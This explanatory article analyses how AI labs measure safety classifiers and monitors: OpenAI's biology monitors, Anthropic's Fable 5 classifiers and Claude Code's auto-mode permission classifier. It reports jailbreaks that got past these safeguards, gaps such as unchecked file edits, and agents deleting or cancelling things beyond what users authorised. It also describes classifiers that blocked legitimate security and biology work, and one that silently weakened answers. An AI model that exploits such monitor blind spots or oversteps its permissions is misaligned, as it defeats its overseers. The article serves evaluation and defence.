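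The card gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. Since the replay contained only unsafe conversations, a monitor that blocked every question about biology would have scored 100%.

### Two tiers with different jobs

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run software for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a level at which the company's internal policy on severe risks requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier monitor. A fast topic classifier flags material about biology, which a slower reasoning model then checks against a written policy. The policy separates general science from two restricted classes: help with weapons, and detailed "dual-use" help that could serve either medicine or an attack. The monitor scans the user's messages, the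 agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

OpenAI tested the tiers separately.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it must pick out | biology, among all conversations | weapons help and high-risk dual-use help, among biology conversations |
| Test material | resembles live traffic | deliberately hard cases |
| Labels | synthetic | biology experts |
| Catch rate | 96.0% | 83.8% |
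| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

OpenAI chose a threshold for the topic classifier that would catch at least 95% of biology content, and accepted the resulting false alarms. Anthropic instead set its thresholds by starting from a limit on refusals. Starting from a catch rate makes sense for a first tier, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

The reasoning monitor's 83.8% came from a much harder test than the earlier 98.7%. The test included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The figure therefore mostly measures how well the monitor handles known weak spots, not the share of attacks it stops in live use. Without the number of test items, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a confidence interval for it.

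### Why the rates don't give an end-to-end figure

The system card gives no catch rate for the two tiers combined. Multiplying their separate rates gives about 80% (0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804), since a harmful answer gets through if either tier misses it. This estimate assumes that the first tier recognises dangerous requests as reliably as other biology content, which is doubtful. Its 96.0% rate covers all biology content, including homework about cells. Dangerous requests may be easier to recognise as biology than the average, or harder if the sender has disguised them.

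If the topic classifier forwarded exactly 96% of the reasoning monitor's hard cases, the two tiers together would catch between 79.8% and 83.8% of them. The lower figure assumes that the tiers miss entirely different items, and the higher one assumes that the reasoning monitor would also have missed everything the topic classifier missed. The combined rate could be much higher on easier material, so 80% is a reasonable guess only for the hard set.

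The main model's own refusals are another layer of protection. In the same card, the agent's underlying model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields. Multiplying its 12.1% miss rate by the reasoning monitor's 16.2% suggests that about 2% of hard prompts would get past both. This is probably optimistic, because a disguised request that gets past one language model is more likely than average to get past another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company later trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce such shared mistakes.

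### Precision in place of a false-positive rate

OpenAI published each tier's precision but not its false-positive rate. Converting one into the other requires the base rate, which the card also omits. With c for the catch rate, q for the precision and b for the share of test items that should be flagged, the earlier precision formula becomes

false-positive rate = c × (1 − q)/q × b/(1 − b).

For the topic classifier, the first two factors come to 0.34, or about 34 false alarms for every 100 real biology items. The false-positive rate was 3.8% if biology made up 10% of the test traffic, and about 0.35% if it made up 1%. Both rates are consistent with the published numbers, and they count only material sent to the second tier, not answers withheld from users.

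The reasoning monitor does block answers, and on its test set it produced about 46 false alarms for every 100 harmful items. OpenAI filled that set with borderline cases, so the result is weak evidence of how often the monitor would stop a biology student in ordinary traffic. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses, but doesn't state how often.

### The same scores under a new model

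The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, repeats the table with the same values. OpenAI explains that it did no additional testing of the monitors because GPT-5 used the same monitor models as ChatGPT agent. Neither card still includes the replay of 309 conversations in its description of the monitors.

Carrying over the scores is partly justified, because an unchanged classifier labels the same text the same way whichever chatbot it monitors. The catch rates on those two test sets therefore still hold. But the monitor also screens the main model's answers, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where older models would have refused. Such answers may be closer to the line between what the policy allows and what it forbids. The users had also changed, since the monitors now screened all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning versions, including, for the first time with a model rated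 High in biology, traffic from outside developers' products.

Of these figures, precision carries over least well from one system to another, because it depends on how much of the traffic is about biology. If that share had been 10% for the agent and 5% for GPT-5, the same topic classifier's precision would have dropped from 73.7% to about 57%.

New red-team results partly make up for the missing re-test. Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good-quality jailbreak reports, which fell into six types. OpenAI examined ten examples of each type. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged the other two to be harmless answers wrongly graded as successes.

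That makes 58 catches and no misses, one short of the 59 needed to claim a catch rate of at least 95%. But if the monitor treats all ten examples of a type alike, the result is effectively six catches out of six, which supports a claim of only about 61%. The check was still useful because the monitor was judging GPT-5's own answers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, and OpenAI was patching it when the system card came out. The institute had access to the content policy and the monitor's written reasoning, which ordinary attackers don't have.

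### What changed by GPT-6 Astra

Later releases also inherited safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the overall approach as similar to the one for earlier models in the series, and when OpenAI updated two GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it kept the safeguards from their original card. A reused safeguard's old score may no longer apply, and for one newer kind of classifier it clearly doesn't.

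This newer kind, an activation classifier, reads the main model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probes do. Activity patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. A catch rate measured on GPT-5.6 therefore can't replace one measured on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026.

Astra's first tier combines activation classifiers with an updated version of the older topic classifiers and sends material to the second tier if any of them flags it. The combination catches at least as much harmful material as either kind would alone, but it also sends more harmless material to the second tier. The gain depends on how much the classifiers' misses overlap. Two classifiers that each catch 96% would together catch 99.8% if their misses were independent, but only 96% if they missed the same items.

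OpenAI built a new set of difficult cases for Astra's monitors from live traffic, its own misuse investigations and synthetic examples. It describes the reasoning monitor's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's. It also reports the end-to-end performance of the two tiers together, which it did not do in the agent and GPT-5 cards. An end-to-end test counts a miss whichever tier caused it, so it avoids the guesswork behind the 80% estimate. The new test set differs from the one that produced the 83.8% figure, so comparing the two results would not show whether the monitor had improved.

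SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, came closer to measuring a false-positive rate, but for the whole safeguarded system rather than the monitor alone. It sent the system both requests that should be refused and harmless ones that should be answered.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | about 1% | 4.7% |

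Astra's safeguards caught more harmful requests than Sol's but wrongly refused almost five times as many harmless ones. If 1% of biology requests were harmful and these rates applied, about 40% of Sol's refusals would be correct, compared with 15% of Astra's. The extra catches may justify the extra wrongful refusals. The test also counts an answer with no real substance as a refusal, so some of the difference may come from how the two models write.

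### Review of accounts as a second chance

All these rates are for single messages or conversations. OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats to look for patterns across a user's activity, and it can ban the account. These patterns matter because OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis from a nuclear and biological security organisation, notes that such a long project makes detection and intervention feasible.

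Consider someone who sends 50 harmful messages. To have a 99% chance of blocking all 50, a monitor would need to catch 99.98% of such messages. Now suppose that three flags trigger a review. To have a 99% chance of flagging at least three of the 50, the monitor needs to catch only about 16%. (Both calculations treat the messages as independent, and the three-flag rule is an invented example.)

The catch rate per message still matters because it determines how much the user obtains before the third flag. An average of 0.6 harmful messages would get through before that flag at a catch rate of 83.8%, compared with about 16 at a catch rate of 16%. More would get through if the review took a few days.

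The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the monitor's misses are independent. A jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will often do so again, so 50 messages using it might produce no flags. OpenAI responds that finding such a jailbreak takes many failed attempts. It says that developing the AI Security Institute's successful attack would in practice have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. That is plausible for the person who develops the attack, but someone who receives a finished method from another person would not set off those flags. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under new accounts.

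When people use the model through another company's product, thousands of them may share one developer account. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets developers distinguish their end users, so OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the rest. After repeated harmful requests, OpenAI may withdraw access from developers who decline to use the identifier.

OpenAI's published test of this process is small. For ChatGPT agent, it ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement system. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. But red-teamers attack far more intensively than a cautious criminal would, and OpenAI doesn't report how many accounts were involved or how many innocent biologists the same rules would have queued for review.

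False flags accumulate too. A researcher who sends 1,000 harmless messages, each with a 0.5% chance of a false flag, has about an 88% chance of getting at least three. Simply counting flags would therefore bring many legitimate scientists under review. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. For Astra, it can respond in steps before it considers a ban, for example by adding monitoring, applying stricter blocking or inviting the user to apply for vetted access.

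A lower catch rate per message is acceptable only if an attacker needs many messages to cause harm. In the Astra card, OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis and as its reason for being less concerned when one response gets past one layer. If a more capable model could give an attacker most of what they needed in a single answer, banning them afterwards would be too late, and the monitor would have to catch nearly every such request the first time.

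## Claude Fable 5: one classifier made stricter, another made more permissive

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names: Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved organisations doing defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5, for the general public, with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Over the next two months Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier to block more and the biology classifier to block less. It reported a catch rate for the cybersecurity classifier and a fall in blocked requests for the biology classifier.

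### A threshold set low on purpose

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the system informs the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback and considers it far better for the user than a refusal. With a fallback, a false alarm disrupts users less, so a strict threshold is easier to accept.

Anthropic set the threshold so the classifiers would block many requests it expected to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. Suppose most dangerous requests score above 0.6, but a few disguised ones score as low as 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 catches them, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the threshold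 may release only something probably harmless.

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like any refusal rate, this includes correct blocks. It also counts sessions rather than requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers refused. If every session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback.

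The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus. The fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, defends the strict launch by arguing that the public would otherwise have had only Opus. That is a good argument for most users, but a weak one for people whose work constantly triggers the classifiers.

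Before the launch, people outside Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

### The bypass, the suspension and the return

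Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Within three days the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. This finding didn't contradict the bug bounty result, which concerned only universal jailbreaks.

On 12 June the government applied export controls to both models. According to Tom's Hardware, the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

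Anthropic said the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its new models. In its own tests, Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

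### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This catch rate is for one attack method, and was measured after Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop that method.

The announcement doesn't state how many attempts Anthropic tested, how many different requests they contained, or whether the training data excluded them. Without those details, it is hard to judge how precise the figure is or how much it reflects memorised examples.

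Testing one technique can't show whether the result extends to others. It could, because Anthropic says it targeted the behaviour in the report, and a classifier that recognises what the model is being asked to produce may catch the same request in a different wording. Confirming this would require tests with new methods of obtaining the same behaviour, preferably written by people who had not seen the training data. Even a perfect result on those tests wouldn't show how well the classifier handles different behaviours, such as requests for malware.

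Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests or just became stricter.

Attacks are so rare among coding requests that even a small increase in the false-positive rate could block many legitimate users for each attack stopped. If the technique mostly gave access to help that weaker models already provide, as Anthropic argues, stopping it could mean blocking those users for little gain in safety.

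The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports in one sentence that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies the phrase only to the new safeguards, but Anthropic's wording covers both versions, including the one that the Amazon researchers had bypassed. The verdict therefore doesn't show how much the retraining improved the classifier.

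According to Paubox, a company that sells secure email, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither statement includes an attack set, a catch rate or a false-positive rate. CAISI's involvement still has some value, because the testers were outside the company and the government had a reason to look for faults before lifting its own order. But nobody else can check the result or repeat the test after the next update.

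### Four categories as a specification

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four categories, which can serve as a test specification.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | What a test should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block all | catch rate |
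| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits | block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking | catch rate |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | allow many, block a large fraction as margin | share blocked, as the size of the margin |
| Benign | secure coding, debugging, incident response | allow, though the margin may block some | false-positive rate |

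The prohibited and high-risk categories form the must-flag list. Anthropic accepts blocks in the low-risk category in order to miss fewer high-risk requests, so a tester should report that category separately. Counting low-risk requests as harmful would give a classifier credit for blocking routine work, while counting them as harmless would treat blocks that Anthropic intended as errors.

According to the list, the classifiers should block all prohibited requests, but it sets no minimum catch rate for release and no limit on the share of benign requests they may block as a margin. Two classifiers could follow the same list with very different margins.

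Some of the labels also depend on facts outside the request. A criminal and a penetration tester hired by a company may ask for identical help, but only the tester has permission. Fable 5's classifiers should block both, so a test based on the list would count the tester's blocked request as a correct catch. The false-positive rate would therefore leave out some legitimate users whose requests were blocked.

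Other labels change over time. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. A test item labelled high-risk in July could become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. The operator would then have to review the labels before comparing old and new scores.

### What defenders complained about

Within days of the launch, security researchers complained that Fable 5 was blocking defensive work. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who wrote that the model refused anything loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Security specialist Matt Suiche thought the filter was reacting to keywords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told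 the trade publication CSO that the system had diverted his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics.

Much of this counts as a false positive under the list Anthropic later published, which puts incident response, news and general descriptions of cyberattacks in the benign category. Blocked penetration testing would not be a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block it.

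Suiche's keyword explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from the time of the launch, put 15 exam questions about computer security to Fable 5, and the classifiers blocked none. With only 15 questions, the true block rate for such questions could be as high as 18%. Exam questions are also short and theoretical, whereas defenders paste in code and log files, so the classifier may respond more to practical material than to vocabulary.

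Anthropic replied that it had deliberately calibrated the filters conservatively, that they were stricter than ideal, and that it would narrow them as soon as possible. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters' interventions.

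Individual complaints can't establish a false-positive rate, since people who had no trouble rarely write about it. Users also can't report a mistake if they don't know that a classifier has intervened. A separate Fable 5 safeguard, against using the model to develop competing frontier models, at first weakened the model's help without telling the user. A researcher with a harmless request might have blamed the model for a poor answer and never reported the mistake. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the interventions visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

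### Weighing a miss by its harm

An ordinary miss rate counts a missed request for a routine security check the same as a missed request for ransomware. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could distinguish them by rating each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The rating adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could find the jailbreak. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level if it seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

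Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been rated severe. The same output from a model today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. But the government had considered the report serious enough to restrict the model. A shared scale could make such disagreements easier to settle, but much depends on who does the scoring, because a developer that rates its own failures has an incentive to rate them low. The comparison with other models also depends on how good the tests are.

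Severity levels would allow a classifier test to weight misses by severity. If each level were five times as serious as the one below it (an invented figure), one missed technique at CJS-3 would matter as much as 25 at CJS-1. A classifier version that missed more low-level techniques but fewer severe ones could then be safer than another version, even with a higher miss rate.

### The biology classifier

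Fable 5's biology classifier was much broader at launch than its cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries because it believed the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and because it did not yet have a more precise classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback.

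The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* roughly estimates the effect on ordinary academic questions. It sent Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
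| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus answered all 120 questions. The test's overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology-related subjects the tester chose, so the results for single subjects are more useful. If the 15 high-school biology questions were a random sample of the subject, the true block rate would be at least 82%. The tester stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with so few questions, a gap this large could easily be chance. The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and blocked requests ended in an error message instead of an answer from Opus.

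On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks on health questions, lab results and coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

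In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no catch rate for either version.

### What the 85% leaves open

Part of the drop may come from extra misses, as with any fall in refusals. For example, the old classifier might trigger 100 fallbacks and the new one 15 on the same traffic. If 10 of the 100 were requests that Anthropic still wanted to block, the new classifier could be catching all of them. If 20 were, it must be missing at least five of those 20, or a quarter.

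Because nearly all biology was blocked at launch, harmful and dual-use requests were probably a small share of the blocked requests. But the share may not have been tiny, since Anthropic counts much professional biology research as dual use. Anthropic did not publish the figure, which would have settled the question.

*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, says of the same improvement that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure was also 85%, but it covered all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. If correct blocks had stayed the same, false alarms must have fallen by more than 85%. The two figures can both be right if correct blocks were a very small part of the total or also fell.

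To publish a re-score, Anthropic would have had to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and report separate catch rates for weapons-related material and dual-use research. The old classifier would probably have scored close to 100% because it blocked almost everything about biology, so the important number would be how many requests it caught that the new one missed. For this kind of harm, Anthropic might reasonably want thousands of independent requests, enough to detect a catch-rate drop of well under 1%.

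The test set would also need harmful requests disguised as the uses that Anthropic had just decided to allow. Such a disguise might work under the new rules, though it gained an attacker little when the classifier also blocked ordinary health and school questions. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Old attacks, written when no biology was allowed, may include few such requests.

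The new classifier may be no worse than the old one, since detailed rules and new training data can reduce false alarms without causing more missed attacks. Anthropic also has other safeguards, including training the main model to refuse harmful requests. But the company published less evidence about misses in biology, where it considered a miss potentially catastrophic, than it had for the low-severity cybersecurity bypass.

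### A fuller re-score in September

Anthropic soon published a better comparison for the cybersecurity classifier in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The card reports a catch rate on harmful requests and block rates on defensive work, alongside results for other Claude models. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale for catching harmful requests. They blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers, but still more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model with a smaller safety margin.

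A top score is reassuring about the requests in the test, but it can't show further improvement and might not reveal a small decline on harder attacks. The choice of test material could also make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic used its monitoring probes to sample traffic for the tests on finding vulnerabilities, so requests that those probes overlook would be missing from the sample. The deployed classifier also uses a probe as its first stage. If the two kinds of probe miss similar requests, the test would leave out some of the requests that the classifier is most likely to miss.

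Anthropic says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to search. Some requests that Fable 5's classifier should have blocked are therefore now allowed. The old test would count them as misses unless its labels were updated.

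The change may affect the technique from the Amazon report, which had led Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. The July classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. If the vulnerabilities were in source code, much of what it blocked was permitted two months later, although writing exploits remained forbidden.

Anthropic loosened both classifiers again in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. After the 85% cut in August, a further 40% cut would leave roughly nine biology blocks for every 100 at launch, if the two measurements are comparable. The latest biology classifier could then be catching every request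 it should block only if those requests made up no more than about 9% of the original blocks.

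## Claude Code's auto mode: catch rates on three test sets and a re-test on unseen attacks

Anthropic has published more detailed results for the classifier used in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask the developer to approve these actions. In auto mode, the classifier decides whether the next action may run without the developer's approval. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August.

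### What the classifier decides

The classifier mainly guards against an agent that tries to help and goes too far. In one example from the company's incident log, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it, so the classifier has to assess what the user authorised as well as how dangerous the action is.

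Claude Code can read and search files without being checked by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because developers can review those edits with version-control software. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Like the latest Constitutional Classifiers, it is a cascade, with a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons before deciding.

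The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to a wrong decision, and the material the agent has read, because it might contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore often can't check facts about an action's target. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

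When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

### The three test sets

In March Anthropic reported results on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

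| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | Overstepping actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, stage one flags about 850 and stage two confirms about 40. But stage two also releases dangerous actions that stage one caught, which accounts for more than half of the misses on both sets of dangerous actions. On data leaks, stage one misses 18 actions and stage two releases another 39. Making stage one stricter would therefore not prevent most of the misses.

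Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

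The 17% miss rate is the least certain figure in the table. Nine misses in 52 give 17.3%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 30%. The interval for data leaks, with 57 misses in 1,000, is narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%. Stage one's 6.6% can't come from a single count out of 52, because three misses would give 5.8% and four would give 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, in which case the 17% might not represent exactly nine misses either.

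The interval also doesn't account for two problems with the 52 actions. An employee refused each action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overstepping that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used this set to tune stage one and to choose which parts of a session the classifier should read. The 17% miss rate is therefore not a held-out result, and the true rate on similar actions could well be higher.

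Anthropic nevertheless calls it "the honest number", and it is more informative than the 5.7% because the 52 actions are real examples of the mistakes the classifier is meant to stop. The synthetic leaks test how well the classifier recognises one kind of harm, often in disguise.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on its hardest task, judging how far the user's permission extends. The paper's benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on shared computers, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many things they could refer to and how much damage a mistake could do.

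For each request, fixed rules determine which targets the user has authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a numbered task when a colleague's job has almost the same name. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them exceeded the user's permission.

| Actions counted | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
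|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The 81.0% miss rate is far above Anthropic's 17%, mostly because the cases were harder. Even among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3%. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, and the classifier often had no way to look up which was which. They warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's, which measure accidental overstepping in everyday work.

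The rest of the gap comes from file edits that the classifier never checked. In the test environment, files inside the project folder recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited these files instead. Auto mode allows such edits without a check. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the classifier.

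How often this happens depends on the setup. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those 78 were file edits. In the other three kinds of work, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions (64%). In many real projects, editing a local list would not delete anything on a remote server, but the exemption matters for some teams because they keep the settings of live systems in project files.

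The labels are another source of error, because a language model applied the rules to each action. A human checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. If the human disagreed equally often across all 253 actions, about 30 labels would be in doubt. Even if all 30 were harmless actions wrongly counted as misses, auto mode would still have missed 76% of the unauthorised actions.

The classifier was also stricter in high-risk settings, where a mistake could do more damage, but this didn't make up for its lack of information about who owns a job. It wrongly blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in high-risk settings, up from 9.2% in low-risk ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

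### Which actions to count

The end-to-end miss rate, 81.0%, answers a user's question: how many unauthorised actions would go ahead? The classifier-only rate, 70.3%, answers a developer's question: how well does the classifier judge what it sees? If s is the share of unauthorised actions that skip the classifier and m is its miss rate on the others, then

end-to-end miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m.

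In AmPermBench, the classifier did not review 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions, so s is 35.9%. Even a perfect classifier would have missed those actions, and one with Anthropic's 17% miss rate would have missed about 47% of the total. Retraining can lower m, the miss rate on reviewed actions, but only a change in what the classifier reviews can lower s. The end-to-end rate combines the two, so a developer who looked only at that rate might spend months improving the wrong one.

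The exempt edits can't produce false alarms, so counting them lowers the false-positive rate from 31.9% to 19.8%. The lower rate measures how often auto mode interrupts authorised work in this test, and the higher rate covers only the actions the classifier reviews. Retries make both rates harder to interpret, because an agent that splits a blocked command into several smaller ones can turn one false alarm into several.

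Counting finished tasks avoids that problem. The agent safely completed 38 of the AmPermBench tasks (29.7%) with all permission checks turned off and 42 (32.8%) in auto mode. Each task ran only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counted outcomes per task. On 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval step. The researchers ran auto mode's rules on an OpenAI model, so the result is evidence about the design but can't give a miss rate for the classifier Anthropic runs.

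Their other test shows why a classifier that reads only the conversation can't catch some harmful actions. In 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% with no approval step, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. Because the visible text is nearly the same in both versions, a stricter setting would mostly block more of both.

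For harm of this kind, better information helped far more than extra caution. Wu and colleagues gave their own classifier a report of what each command had done in an isolated copy of the project. With the report, the classifier blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the twins.

### People as the baseline

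Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with the approval prompts it replaces. A research company hired 1,053 testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The company recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic tested the classifier on the same commands.

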